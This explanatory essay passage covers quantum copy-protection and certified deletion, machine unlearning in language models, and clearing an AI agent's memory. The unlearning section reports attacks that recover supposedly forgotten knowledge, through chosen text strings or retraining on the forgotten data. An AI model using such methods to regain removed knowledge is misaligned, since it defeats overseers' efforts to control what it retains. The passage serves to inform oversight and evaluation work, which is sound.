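Some contrived programs cannot be copy-protected even though nobody can learn them from their answers, according to a result by Ananth and La Placa described in *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020). The result depends on assumptions about which computations are hard for quantum computers, which *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* (2020) states. Aaronson's general construction relies on an oracle, an imaginary black box that everyone can query and nobody can open. *More is Less* (2026) still uses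 one. Someone with unlimited computing power could break any scheme of this kind.

Quantum states also do not provide one-time programs in general. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024) explains that the user can run the program on one input, read the answer, reverse the computation and then use the state on another input.

### Proof of deletion

Someone who promises to delete an ordinary encrypted file can secretly keep a copy and decrypt it if the key leaks. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) uses Wiesner's four states to prevent this. The sender encodes random bits in qubits, some as 0 or 1 and others as + or −, without revealing which are which. The first group of bits scrambles the message, and the second serves as checks.

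To delete the message, the recipient measures every qubit with the + or − measurement and sends the results to the sender, who compares them with the check bits. The recipient's measurement also destroys the bits that scrambled the message, so the recipient could not read it even with the key. A recipient who tried to save those bits by using the 0 or 1 measurement instead would get random results for the check bits. With 100 check bits and no allowance for noise, the chance of passing would be 2^−100.

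Broadbent and Islam point out that the recipient must not have the key before sending the certificate. Someone who has both the key and the qubits can read the message without disturbing the qubits, then produce a valid certificate. An agent that needed the message for its work would already have read it, so the certificate would not be evidence that the agent had forgotten anything.

Certified deletion suits storage better. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026) describes a scheme that lets a customer with an ordinary connection store encrypted data on a server as a quantum state. The customer can either check whether the data has leaked to anyone else, or retrieve it and at the same time verify that the server has deleted it. The server needs quantum hardware.

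### Quantum schemes in practice

These methods are still far from everyday use. Ryo Nishimaki, a cryptographer at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, hopes that proof of deletion will one day let companies lend apps and films. In NTT's *Ensuring Safe and Secure Information Communication for the Future* (2026), he calls his research "purely theoretical" and says no machines are available to test it.

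Simpler schemes need only devices that prepare and measure single qubits, but the qubits must be stored between those two steps. Mamann, Nieddu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum cryptography integrating an optical quantum memory*, ran Wiesner's money scheme with a storage step for the first time. They stored qubits in a cloud of laser-cooled caesium atoms for one microsecond and retrieved about 77 percent of the qubits. They calculated that the scheme would remain secure for storage times of up to six microseconds in their setup, and they expect that better versions could last much longer.

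Security required retrieving more than half the qubits from the memory. If shops accepted banknotes with half the qubits missing, a cheat could spend each half of one banknote at a different shop, claiming that the memory had lost the other half.

Other materials keep quantum states intact for far longer. *Practical quantum tokens* (Kukharchyk, Boche and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 18 hours for rare-earth ions, but still describes building a suitable memory as an unsolved challenge. *Anonymous Quantum Tokens with Classical Verification* (Gavinsky, Gilboa and colleagues, 2025) presents single-use money whose users need no long-term quantum memory. Copy-protected software is harder still, because its owner has to run computations on the stored state, while a bank only has to recognise a banknote.

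### Removing knowledge from a model

Suppose a company trained a model on a customer's medical records, and the customer asks the company to remove them. The dependable method is to retrain the model from scratch without those records, which is very expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning tries to get a similar result by adjusting the existing model.

Ordinary training changes a model's parameters to make the training text more probable. Gradient ascent, a common unlearning method, changes them to make the text to be forgotten less probable, usually while training on other text to preserve the model's abilities. Another method trains the model to answer questions about the text to be forgotten with "I don't know."

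A model that stops giving an answer may still contain it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, concludes that many existing methods hide knowledge instead of erasing it. In one study it covers, attackers recovered 54 percent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge by adding specially chosen strings of text to their questions. In other studies, such knowledge could return after further training on unrelated data.

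Researchers also test unlearning by retraining the model on the material it was meant to forget. This material contains the answers and would teach them to any model, so the useful comparison is with a model that was never trained on it before. If the unlearned model recovers the answers faster, it probably still had part of them.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison with Meta's Llama 2 and TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. After unlearning, the researchers trained each model on the forgotten questions and measured how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones again. Models treated with gradient ascent, or trained to say they didn't know, quickly recovered the answers. A new method, DareU, resisted relearning better, but not as well as retraining from scratch.

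An unlearning method can score well and still be weakened by retraining the model on what it forgot. In *BLADE* (2026), an AI judge scored eight unlearning methods on a 3-billion-parameter model that had to forget the smallest of three sets of TOFU questions. Each score combined how well the model forgot with how well it kept its other abilities. The new method, also called BLADE, scored 0.970 out of 1. An earlier method, PDU, scored 0.828, and the other six scored between 0.220 and 0.640. In a separate test, the researchers applied BLADE and PDU to models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, then trained the models on the forgotten questions. A single pass through the questions weakened the unlearning in both cases.

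*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why further training can restore knowledge that a model was made to forget. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and most of the variation in these lists lies along a few dominant directions. Existing unlearning methods mainly change the model along those directions, and further training easily reverses the changes. Changes along minor directions last longer, and a method that targets them reduced the recovery of removed knowledge in tests on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and a dataset called Years.

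Unlearning is improving, but a supervisor should be wary of refunding part of an agent's acquisition budget because someone has applied unlearning, since further training might bring the knowledge back. Filtering the text out before training avoids this problem, but only if the developer knows in advance what to leave out.

### Clearing an agent's memory

An agent's notes and files are much easier to clear, because they are separate from the model. A supervisor can delete a file, check that it is gone and restart the agent with an empty working text. The model's parameters have not changed, so the restarted agent knows only what it learned in training and whatever is still in its files.

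It is hard to find everything that came from the deleted file. Suppose an agent reads a confidential price list, saves a summary in its notes, writes a program that uses ten of the prices and emails two of them to another agent. Deleting the list leaves the summary, the program and the email in place. A search for exact wording might find a copied paragraph but would miss a summary that says "about a third cheaper than last year" and a program that contains only the numbers. There may also be backups. Nishimaki points out in the interview with NTT that on ordinary computers nobody can prove that no copies remain.

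A supervisor can avoid much of the search by saving a copy of the agent's entire memory before the agent reads the list. Restoring that copy removes the summary and the program, even if nobody knows they exist, along with any unrelated work the agent has done since. But it doesn't unsend the email, and if the developer has since trained the model on the agent's logs, it doesn't remove what the model learned.

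Limiting access and execution is therefore easier than taking back what an agent has learned. An agent with an expired licence or a used one-time memory still needs something that a server or device can withhold. Once the agent has learned the price list, it can use the prices without asking anyone.
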